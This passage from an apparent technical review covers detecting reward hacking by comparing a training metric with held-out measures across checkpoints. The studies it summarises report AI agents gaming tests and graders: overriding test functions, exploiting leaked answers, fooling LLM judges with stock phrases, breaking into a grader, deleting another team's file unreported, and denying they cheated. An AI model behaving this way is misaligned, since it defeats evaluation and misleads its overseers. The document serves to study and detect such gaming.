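Evaluators sometimes try to correct a score using only a count of the cheated runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 transcripts from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The lower figure counts every cheated pass as a failure, so it probably understates what the models could do. Excluding the cheated runs overstates it if agents cheat mainly on tasks they find hard. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, counting runs with retrieved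 fixes as failures gives a score of about 32%, while excluding those runs gives at least 75%. Rerunning the tasks under strict conditions avoids the choice between these corrections.

Most counts of reward hacking depend on a judge to decide what is cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting the shortcuts themselves. They gave agents text games and access to a simulated file system. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution, and the software logged a hack whenever an agent opened it. In others, the game's source code had a bug that the agent could exploit, or the agent could read or alter its opponent's instructions. This makes detection automatic, but only for the planted shortcuts. It also means that an agent is counted as hacking even if it opens the solution file while just exploring.

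Roth and colleagues report two numbers for each model. The hack rate is the share of trajectories, each three games in a row, that include at least one hack. The hack-free win rate is the share of games without a hack that the model wins. Across 12 models, the hack rate averaged 17.2% and the hack-free win rate averaged 52.1%. Reporting the two rates separately distinguishes a model that loses without hacking from one that wins by hacking.

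Inability can be a cause of hacking as well as an alternative explanation for a gap. When the researchers made games harder, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, the hack rate rose for most models and games. The weaker models in *SpecBench* may really have hacked more often, because there were more tasks they couldn't solve. The same effect probably makes the hack-free win rate too high, since games without hacking are more likely to be easy ones.

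Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, is the broadest current count. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 is at 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance could easily change the order of models with rates this low, but it cannot explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but funds its public tests itself.

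Some of what Gray Swan counts would never appear as a gap between scores. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent may be able to manage disk space well, in which case a second test of that ability would show nothing wrong. Conversely, a gap can reveal an exploit that auditors don't recognise, even if nobody knows how it works.

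Counting how often agents cheat requires evidence of what they did, because their own accounts are unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Rates also vary greatly with the setting. In the study by Kouremetis, telling models not to cheat lowered the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents that worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The type of shortcut also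 matters. In the games of Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file, but it exploited bugs in the source code in 28% of trajectories.

Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of this variation. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR found that the model tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In Cursor's study, the same model lost less than a point on either benchmark when the shortcuts were closed. The tasks were different, and an attempt to hack may fail or leave the score unchanged. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model's cheating rate from another benchmark to tell whether a particular training metric is inflated.

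## Comparing two measures during training

The comparisons so far were of finished models and finished programs. A developer can also compare the two measures during training, because training software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Running both tests on each checkpoint shows whether the two scores rise together.

### A model compared with its earlier checkpoints

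In the score model, a test's score is $a_t + b_t C$ plus method effects, exploits and noise. Take the score at a later checkpoint and subtract the score of an earlier one on the same test:

$$\Delta S_t = b_t\,\Delta C + \Delta M_t + \Delta E_t + \Delta \varepsilon_t$$

The constant $a_t$ has dropped out, and so has any method effect that stays the same during training, such as a weakness at multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't matter if one test is harder than the other. The developer only needs to know how many points the sibling measure normally rises for each point gained on the training metric, which is $b_2/b_1$. The developer can estimate this ratio from clean runs, in which the model has no exploit to learn.

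Suppose that in clean runs, the sibling measure rises 0.75 points for each point gained on the training metric. In a new run, the metric first rises from 50 to 70 and the sibling from 40 to 55, as expected. The metric then rises from 70 to 90, but the sibling only rises from 55 to 56. The sibling should have gained 15 points and reached 70, so it is 14 points short. The one point it gained accounts for about 1.3 points on the metric, which leaves nearly 19 of the metric's 20-point gain unexplained.

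Subtracting the raw scores would have been misleading here because the difference grew from 10 to 15 points in the first half of the run, when nothing was wrong.

This method detects only changes, so it misses inflation already present at the first checkpoint, such as inflation from answers memorised before this stage of training. The rate of 0.75 may also not hold at every score. If the sibling measure flattens out at high scores, a clean run that stopped at 70 is a poor guide to the expected rate between 70 and 90. Someone also has to judge that the clean runs were clean, just as ConStat's users have to trust their reference models.

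### Proxy and gold reward models

The best-known curves showing two measures diverging during optimisation come from work on chatbots. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far this training can go before the answers get worse. Because human labels are expensive, the study replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels.

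The researchers then raised the proxy score in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Either way, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score followed

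$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held at 60,000.

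Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore raises the limit by only about 12%. More data only slightly postpones the point at which further optimisation stops helping.

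A widening difference between proxy and gold scores does not require an exploit. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, optimisation partly selects for the noise. With normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score, where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ the noise. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the rate is 0.75, as in the invented clean runs. Under this model the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A sibling measure that falls while the training metric rises is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than one that lags behind at a steady rate.

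Developers who train real models have no gold score. A sibling measure is another imperfect test, so comparing the two measures across checkpoints produces the same kind of curves, but developers can be less certain which curve to believe.

### Why a correlation measured before training can fail

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking on this parting of scores. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

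$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. The self-driving cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but left the cars behind them on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

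The same thing happened in all five environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, before and after unrestricted training on the proxy:

| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewarded speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic policy | Left out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
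| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Put the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | Used a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewarded a spot from which all plants looked watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The correlation $r$ is an average over what the base policy does, and human drivers almost never stop permanently on an on-ramp. The values that the two rewards assign to this behaviour therefore have almost no effect on $r$, but training can later make the behaviour common.

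Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and write $\tilde g$ for the gain in proxy reward and $g$ for the gain in true reward. Then

$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Take a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. The formula guarantees a true gain only while $\chi^2$ stays below about 5.3. Suppose one kind of action makes up 0.1% of the base policy's steps and 10% of the trained policy's, with everything else in its old proportions. That alone puts $\chi^2$ at 9.8, and the true reward may have fallen by 0.4 standard deviations.

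Benchmarks have the same weakness. A correlation between two tests across existing models is a starting point for comparing checkpoints, but it does not guarantee the result.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) addresses this problem by training a policy for the worst case among all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. If the base policy never takes an action in some situation, the correlation doesn't limit how bad that action could be there, so the trained policy has to avoid it. In the paper's experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalises distance from the base policy, and remained competitive on the true reward.

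Choosing $r$ is difficult because it is a correlation with a reward that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. But the worst case depends on the assumed $r$, and they acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to choose it.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is stricter than the one most evaluators use. In the invented run, the sibling measure rose from 40 to 56, so the run would not count as hacking under their definition even if the sibling measure were the true reward. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the starting model would see a gain of 16 points, and would need the clean runs to see that the gain should have been 30.

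### Training runs in which models learned to hack

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard programming problems. The grading software called a function that contained the test cases, and the researchers had left a flaw that let a solution replace the tests by defining its own function of the same name. The prompt mentioned the function but not the flaw. Before training, the model replaced the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It learned the exploit in 80 to 100 training steps (updates of its weights), and after 200 steps, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written itself. Models trained without the flaw did this about 0% of the time.

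Another 14% of answers solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests. The original tests, run where the model can't change them, are a good sibling measure, but these answers pass them too. Comparing scores therefore detects the exploit only once the model stops solving the problems, which can be well after it has learned to replace the tests.

In April 2026, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, reported training runs in which the prompt gave the answer away. In the mathematics problems, for instance, it appeared disguised as a problem ID. Accuracy in training shot up while accuracy on test problems stagnated or fluctuated. They also measured "true accuracy", which counts an answer only if it stays correct when a wrong hint replaces the right one. The table compares an early checkpoint (step 10 for mathematics,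 step 20 for code) with the end of training:

| | Accuracy with the leak | True accuracy | True accuracy after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.0% to 67.9% | 30.5% to 5.7% | 48.4% |
| Code | 49.5% to 81.9% | 19.6% to 16.2% | 36.5% |

In mathematics, the two measures moved in opposite directions by about 25 points each. On the code problems, true accuracy barely fell, and the damage is clear mainly from a comparison with the clean run, which ended 20 points higher.

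The model may still have been able to do the mathematics despite the 5.7%. A model that has learned to rely on hints will follow a wrong one even when it can solve the problem, and this measure counts that as a failure. Testing the same model without hints would show how much ability was left.

The study mainly aimed to detect hacking from inside the model. For each answer, the researchers computed how training on its written reasoning would change the model's weights. They compressed this "gradient fingerprint", sorted the fingerprints into two clusters, and had a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contained the hacks. On logic and code problems, the method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of around 80%, while a language model that read the reasoning reached about 40% on logic and 10% on code. In mathematics,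 the fingerprints worked before hacking became dominant, at around step 20, but got worse once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because two clusters did not suit such lopsided data.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers often have a language model grade answers against a list of criteria, or rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in such a grader. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and healthcare tasks, and added half a point to the grade whenever an answer had a certain feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise of itself. The training metric was the grade with the bonus, and the sibling measure was the grade without it. Because the two measures use the same scale, the difference between their averages is exactly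 half the share of answers with the feature, though few comparisons outside a laboratory will be this exact.

Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking. To date its onset, the researchers smoothed the curves and found the first step at which the average difference and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They did this for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, and tended to be earlier for features that already occurred often in good answers. In most runs, the choice of thresholds changed the onset by fewer than 20 steps, but with the format bonus it could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The format was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce even on request, so that exploit spread slowly and had no clear beginning.

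The researchers then tested whether monitors could find the onset without seeing the grade that left out the bonus. Two fixed monitors, which read the answers from each step separately, missed three of the six runs. Giving them the training score as well did not help. One of them also raised an alarm at step 332 of a run whose reference onset was step 478. An agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own calculations found the onset in all six runs, on average 20 steps from the reference onset. Comparing checkpoints helps because a model's praise for its own answer is easy to notice only next to earlier answers that lacked it.

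### Delay and noise between checkpoints

Scores wobble from one checkpoint to the next even when nothing is wrong. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 2 points from this source. The shortfall combines four scores, two of them multiplied by 0.75, so its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2 \times (0.75 \times 2)^2 + 2 \times 2^2} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

The shortfall of 14 points is four standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance. But if the developer sets the alarm at two standard deviations, or 7 points, an exploit has to inflate the training metric by more than 9 points before the alarm is likely to sound. The sensitivity calculation for finished models involves the same trade-off. During training, though, every checkpoint answers the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out.

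Averaging three neighbouring checkpoints at each end would lower the 9 points to about 5 if their errors are independent, but it would mean waiting for two more checkpoints. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. With an alarm at two standard deviations and 50 checkpoints, a run without reward hacking would produce about one false alarm on average.

A developer can estimate the noise from a single run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the spread of scores over a run's last few checkpoints closely tracked the variation between runs that differed only in their random starting weights ($R^2$ of 0.82) or in the order of the training data (0.86). A useful sibling measure needs more than low noise, because it must also change when the capability improves. In the same paper, HellaSwag scores were steady between checkpoints but hardly distinguished one model from another, while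 ARC-Challenge scores were noisier but distinguished models better.

Hacking can become dominant before this procedure detects it. In the mathematics runs with leaked answers, this took about 20 steps, so a developer who tested every 50 steps would have found a thoroughly hacked model at the first check. Past runs are an imperfect guide to when to test. *SimHack* (2026) found that the onset of hacking depends on the training recipe and chance, as well as on how inclined the model is to hack at the start. Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem and when easy problems came before hard ones. The paper's simulator predicts the onset without running the training, with a median error of 11.3%.

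Other researchers look for signs of reward hacking that appear before it affects scores. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that before models hack regularly, they learn to predict what the grader will accept and where that differs from a correct solution. Probes for this ability forecast the onset and severity of later hacking when few answers were hacks.

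In April 2026, EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the rate of exploits while they were still rare by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards one. The early estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, partly because the first exploits looked like accidents. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating. The trend in the estimates across checkpoints was more useful than their level, and correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit later took hold from ten in which it didn't. This was an easy test, because most of the ten came from models never trained on exploits. The study also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

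Scores can even improve while exploits become more common. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), agents work through tasks such as repairing data files, and software logs any shortcuts they take. DeepSeek-V3, which after its initial training was mainly fine-tuned on examples, took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the same initial training followed directly by reinforcement learning, took one in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Its success rate on hidden checks was also slightly higher, 81.2% against 77.8%, so the scores alone would look like progress. The models are not successive checkpoints of one run, and Thaman notes that they differ in their whole later training, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase in shortcuts reinforcement learning caused.

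### Capability lost for other reasons

A sibling measure can also fall because training damaged the model. In the rubric experiments, even runs with no planted bonus lowered scores on some tests. After clean training on instruction-following, Qwen3-4B rose from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench, which tests that skill, but fell from 10.3 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard, a broader test in which a language model compares answers. The model that had learned to praise itself scored only 23.7 on IFBench but 10.5 on Arena-Hard. A developer using Arena-Hard as the sibling measure would have suspected the clean run and passed the hacked one. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the hacked model's style led the Arena-Hard grader to favor its answers too.

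The healthcare runs show why a clean run is useful for comparison. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Clean training raised the score to 47.4, while two of the hacked models reached only 43.2 and 44.4. Without the clean run, those two scores would look like modest progress.

A software fault could also hold back the sibling measure without any exploit. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL, a widely used training library, that made it compute the wrong updates while the loss fell normally and the scores appeared to improve. No one noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

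Tests of unrelated abilities help to separate these causes. If a model training for mathematics gets worse at reading and coding as well as on a second mathematics test, general damage is more likely than an exploit confined to the training metric. Clean runs with the same recipe also help, because they show ordinary forgetting too, so the expected rate already includes it. Both checks soon stop working if the developer also uses the sibling measure to choose checkpoints, because that measure is then no longer held out.

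## When the same exploit raises both measures

Keeping a sibling measure out of training does not guarantee that it will expose an exploit, because the same exploit may raise the sibling's score too. Suppose an exploit adds $E$ points to the training metric. It also adds points to the sibling measure, and after conversion to the training metric's scale these amount to a share $t$ of $E$. The score that the sibling measure leads one to expect then rises by $tE$, and the gap contains only the remainder:

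$$G = E - tE = (1-t)E$$

If $t$ is 0.8, ten points of inflation leave a gap of 2 points. The smallest gap that two tests of 300 items each can reliably detect is about 9 points, as calculated earlier, so the inflation would have to exceed about 45 points before anyone was likely to notice it.

| Share carried over ($t$) | Gap left by 10 points of inflation | Inflation needed for a gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|
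| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

If a model deserves a score above 55%, an exploit cannot inflate that score by 45 points, so at $t = 0.8$ the comparison cannot reliably catch the exploit. An exploit can also raise the sibling measure more than the training metric. Then $t$ is above 1 and the gap is negative, as if the training metric were too strict.

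Evaluators rarely know $t$, but the deliberately contaminated models in the ConStat experiments allow a rough estimate. On GSM8K, the gap was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. If memorisation did not help the models with the new questions, the comparison with reworded questions missed about 56% of the inflation, so $t$ was about 0.56.

### Shared questions, formats and test environments

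The most direct way for one exploit to raise both measures is for the two tests to share a source of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from two public leaderboards, one from the company Hugging Face and one from Stanford. Both take their questions from MMLU, although most questions on the first have ten answer options and those on the second have four. A model that had memorised MMLU would probably gain on both, so a developer who used one leaderboard to check the other would see little or no gap. Bean and colleagues found that such overlap is common.

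Two tests can also reward the same presentation even when their questions are entirely different. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained models to write summaries that a fixed language-model judge would score highly. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. The models had learned to use more bullet points, headings and words. One repetitive summary in bullet points got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people, while a clear one got 8.1 and 7.9. A second test with a similar judge would probably overrate the repetitive summary too.

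Akter and colleagues look for this exploit without a second test. They change an answer's format while keeping its content, then change its content while keeping its format, and compare the effects on the judge's score. If format accounts for most of the effect, they flag the answer. Their full detector, which also tracks the judge's agreement with people and checks the reasoning, found 78.6% of the answers that human annotators marked as gaming, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. The format check works even when $t$ is 1, but only for features the evaluator thinks to vary.

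The test environment is a third way for one exploit to raise both measures. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models using web search to look up benchmark answers. Hugging Face hosted many of these benchmarks, and blocking its site lowered the models' performance by about 15%. If a developer had taken both the training metric and the sibling measure from that site, looking up answers would have inflated both. Reference models with the same web access would also have inflated scores, making the problem harder to detect.

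NIST also cites METR's finding that models altered tests or scoring code, or obtained a reference solution that the grader checked against. An early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, left out the submission criteria, and Claude Opus 5 broke into the grader instead of completing the task. An agent that can take over a grader can raise every score the grader produces, regardless of the questions. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons between models unfair because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

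Finally, both tests may miss the same cases. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* scored each program with a flawed checker and a secure one, and used the difference as a measure of hacking. Many of the positive differences came from genuine attempts with bugs, which the flawed checker had too few test cases to catch. If the secure checker had also lacked those cases, the faulty programs would have received full marks from both, as EvilGenie's heuristic solutions did.

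### Judges and reward models that make the same mistakes

An evaluator who distrusts one language-model judge can have another judge score the same answers, but this helps less if both judges make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with reward models. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models from five base models that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary answers, all 25 were about equally accurate. They then had one reward model pick the best of several answers and the others score its choice. Reward models with the same base model overrated the choice, while those with a different base model scored it much lower. A second judge built on the same base model would therefore have missed part of the inflation.

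Combining five reward models with different base models gave better results than using one. In one comparison, summaries chosen by the combination beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that all the combined models rewarded. In the human preference data, about 8% of the assistant's answers were in list format, among both preferred and rejected answers. After training for helpfulness, about 50% were. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The researchers attribute these exploits to training that moves a model's answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

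Their two evaluators were a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and PaLM 2, which had not seen them. PaLM 2's ratings revealed more reward hacking. The larger reward model was held out from optimisation, but it had inherited some of the same errors from the data.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a shared exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution, and the model in training had learned to write only a stock opening phrase. The researchers then gave ten such empty answers to other judges. The table shows the average share that each judge accepted on a set of questions from many subjects. Dividing each share by the share for Qwen2.5-72B gives $t$ for a developer who trains against that judge and checks the result with another.

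| Judge | Empty answers accepted | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (used in training) | 51.4% | |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 0.18 |
| o1 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

A judge from another company would not have helped if that judge was LLaMA3-70B, but a smaller judge from the same family would have exposed most of the inflation. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the exploit is crude enough that a developer who read a few answers would notice it. Even so, o1 accepted one of the phrases 10.8% of the time on another set of questions. Majority voting did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. Retraining judges on 20,000 answers that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong brought acceptance close to zero, but only for exploits of this kind.

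Judges also share ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Stanford leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, second opinions from other models will become less useful as models improve.

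Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

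$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, while Kohli's model of independent judges predicts 0.01%. People disagree about many of the items, so errors are more frequent than they would be in marking arithmetic, for example. But the result was much the same on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

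How large a $t$ does a correlation of this size imply? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that two judges both accept as

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that each judge accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and $\rho$ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Independent judges would both accept 4%.

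Suppose that training teaches a model to give only those wrong answers that the first judge accepts, picked at random from all such answers. The share of its wrong answers that the first judge accepts rises 80 points, from 20% to 100%. The second judge accepts 9.8/20 of them, or 49%, a rise of 29 points. So $t$ is 29/80, or 0.36, the same as $\rho$. The two are equal for any two judges with equal error rates. When $t$ is 0.36, inflation has to exceed 14 points to leave a gap of 9.

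Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, and measured correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Switching to another family would lower the 14 points only to about 12. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families. The second judge's accuracy mattered more than who had made it.

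We can still infer little about a particular exploit from an average correlation. The empty answers carried over to one judge with a $t$ of 1.29 and to another with a $t$ of 0.01, because training reinforces whichever of a judge's errors raise the model's score most reliably, rather than a random sample of them.

Training against several judges at once makes shared errors the only ones worth exploiting. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of judge $j$ into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. For the average of $J$ judges,

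$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the average and $D$ measures how much the judges disagree. Adding judges shrinks the second part of the error and leaves $c$ untouched, and $c$ does not appear in the disagreement at all. Judges can therefore agree closely and all be wrong.

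They also proved that no analysis of the judges' scores can reveal $c$. If the true quality of some answers rises by any amount and the shared error falls by the same amount, every score stays the same, so separating the two requires information from outside the panel. The value of $c$ matters more when a developer chooses from more answers. When the developer picks the best of $K$ answers by the judges' average, the expected overstatement of its quality can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$. The upper limit on this overstatement is 2.6 standard deviations of $\bar e$ for 32 answers and 4.3 for 10,000.

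Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of reward models grows, the outcome of training with them approaches that of training on their long-run average. If that average equals the true reward, adding reward models removes the hacking. If the reward models share a bias, the trained model ends up with it.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K without giving the model or the evaluator the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that the evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply, because the model had learned to assert that its answer was right in ways the evaluator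 accepted. Averaging the rewards from four evaluators smoothed the curve but did not prevent the collapse.

Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the exploit. One likely reason is that the logarithm has no lower limit, so a confident "no" on a few problems lowers the score more than the exploit raises it on many others.

### Hacking as a skill that transfers

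In all these cases, the exploit worked on both measures because they had the same weakness. A model that learns to find and exploit weaknesses in general can also raise its scores on two tests with different weaknesses.

EleutherAI investigated this with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. It fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded with about 35% of the types they had not been trained on. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

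The second pair of numbers is the relevant one, because a developer who runs a sibling measure does not ask the model to cheat. Suppose a model exploits the training metric on every problem it can't solve, and finds a way to exploit the sibling measure on 25% of them. If the two tests are equally hard, $t$ is about 0.25, and the inflation needed for a 9-point gap rises from 9 points to 12. At Qwen's rate, the inflation needed would hardly change. Both rates may be too high for ordinary tests, because the problem descriptions contained hints that could help a model work out the exploit.

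The fine-tuning seems to have changed the models' inclination to hack more than their skill at it. With a few exceptions, it made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Models also don't usually learn to hack by being fine-tuned on examples. When EleutherAI trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning, the models picked up exploits very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for some.

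In earlier experiments, reward hacking also transferred between tasks outside programming. Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own highest-scoring answers to four sets of tasks that rewarded faults such as telling people what they already believed. On four other sets, its rate of hacking rose 2.6-fold on average, though the increases ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points. In later work with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm raised the success rate of hacks that did serious harm from 28% to 78%. All of those tasks had a similar structure and included an explanation of how the model would be scored, so the transfer may be smaller between very different tests.

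Evaluators can test whether a model is hacking the sibling measure itself by making that measure impossible to pass honestly. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic did this with common benchmarks, so that any success had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

### How a held-out measure becomes a target

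A sibling measure can lose its independence through use. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best sibling score, that score has influenced the final model even though no version was trained on it.

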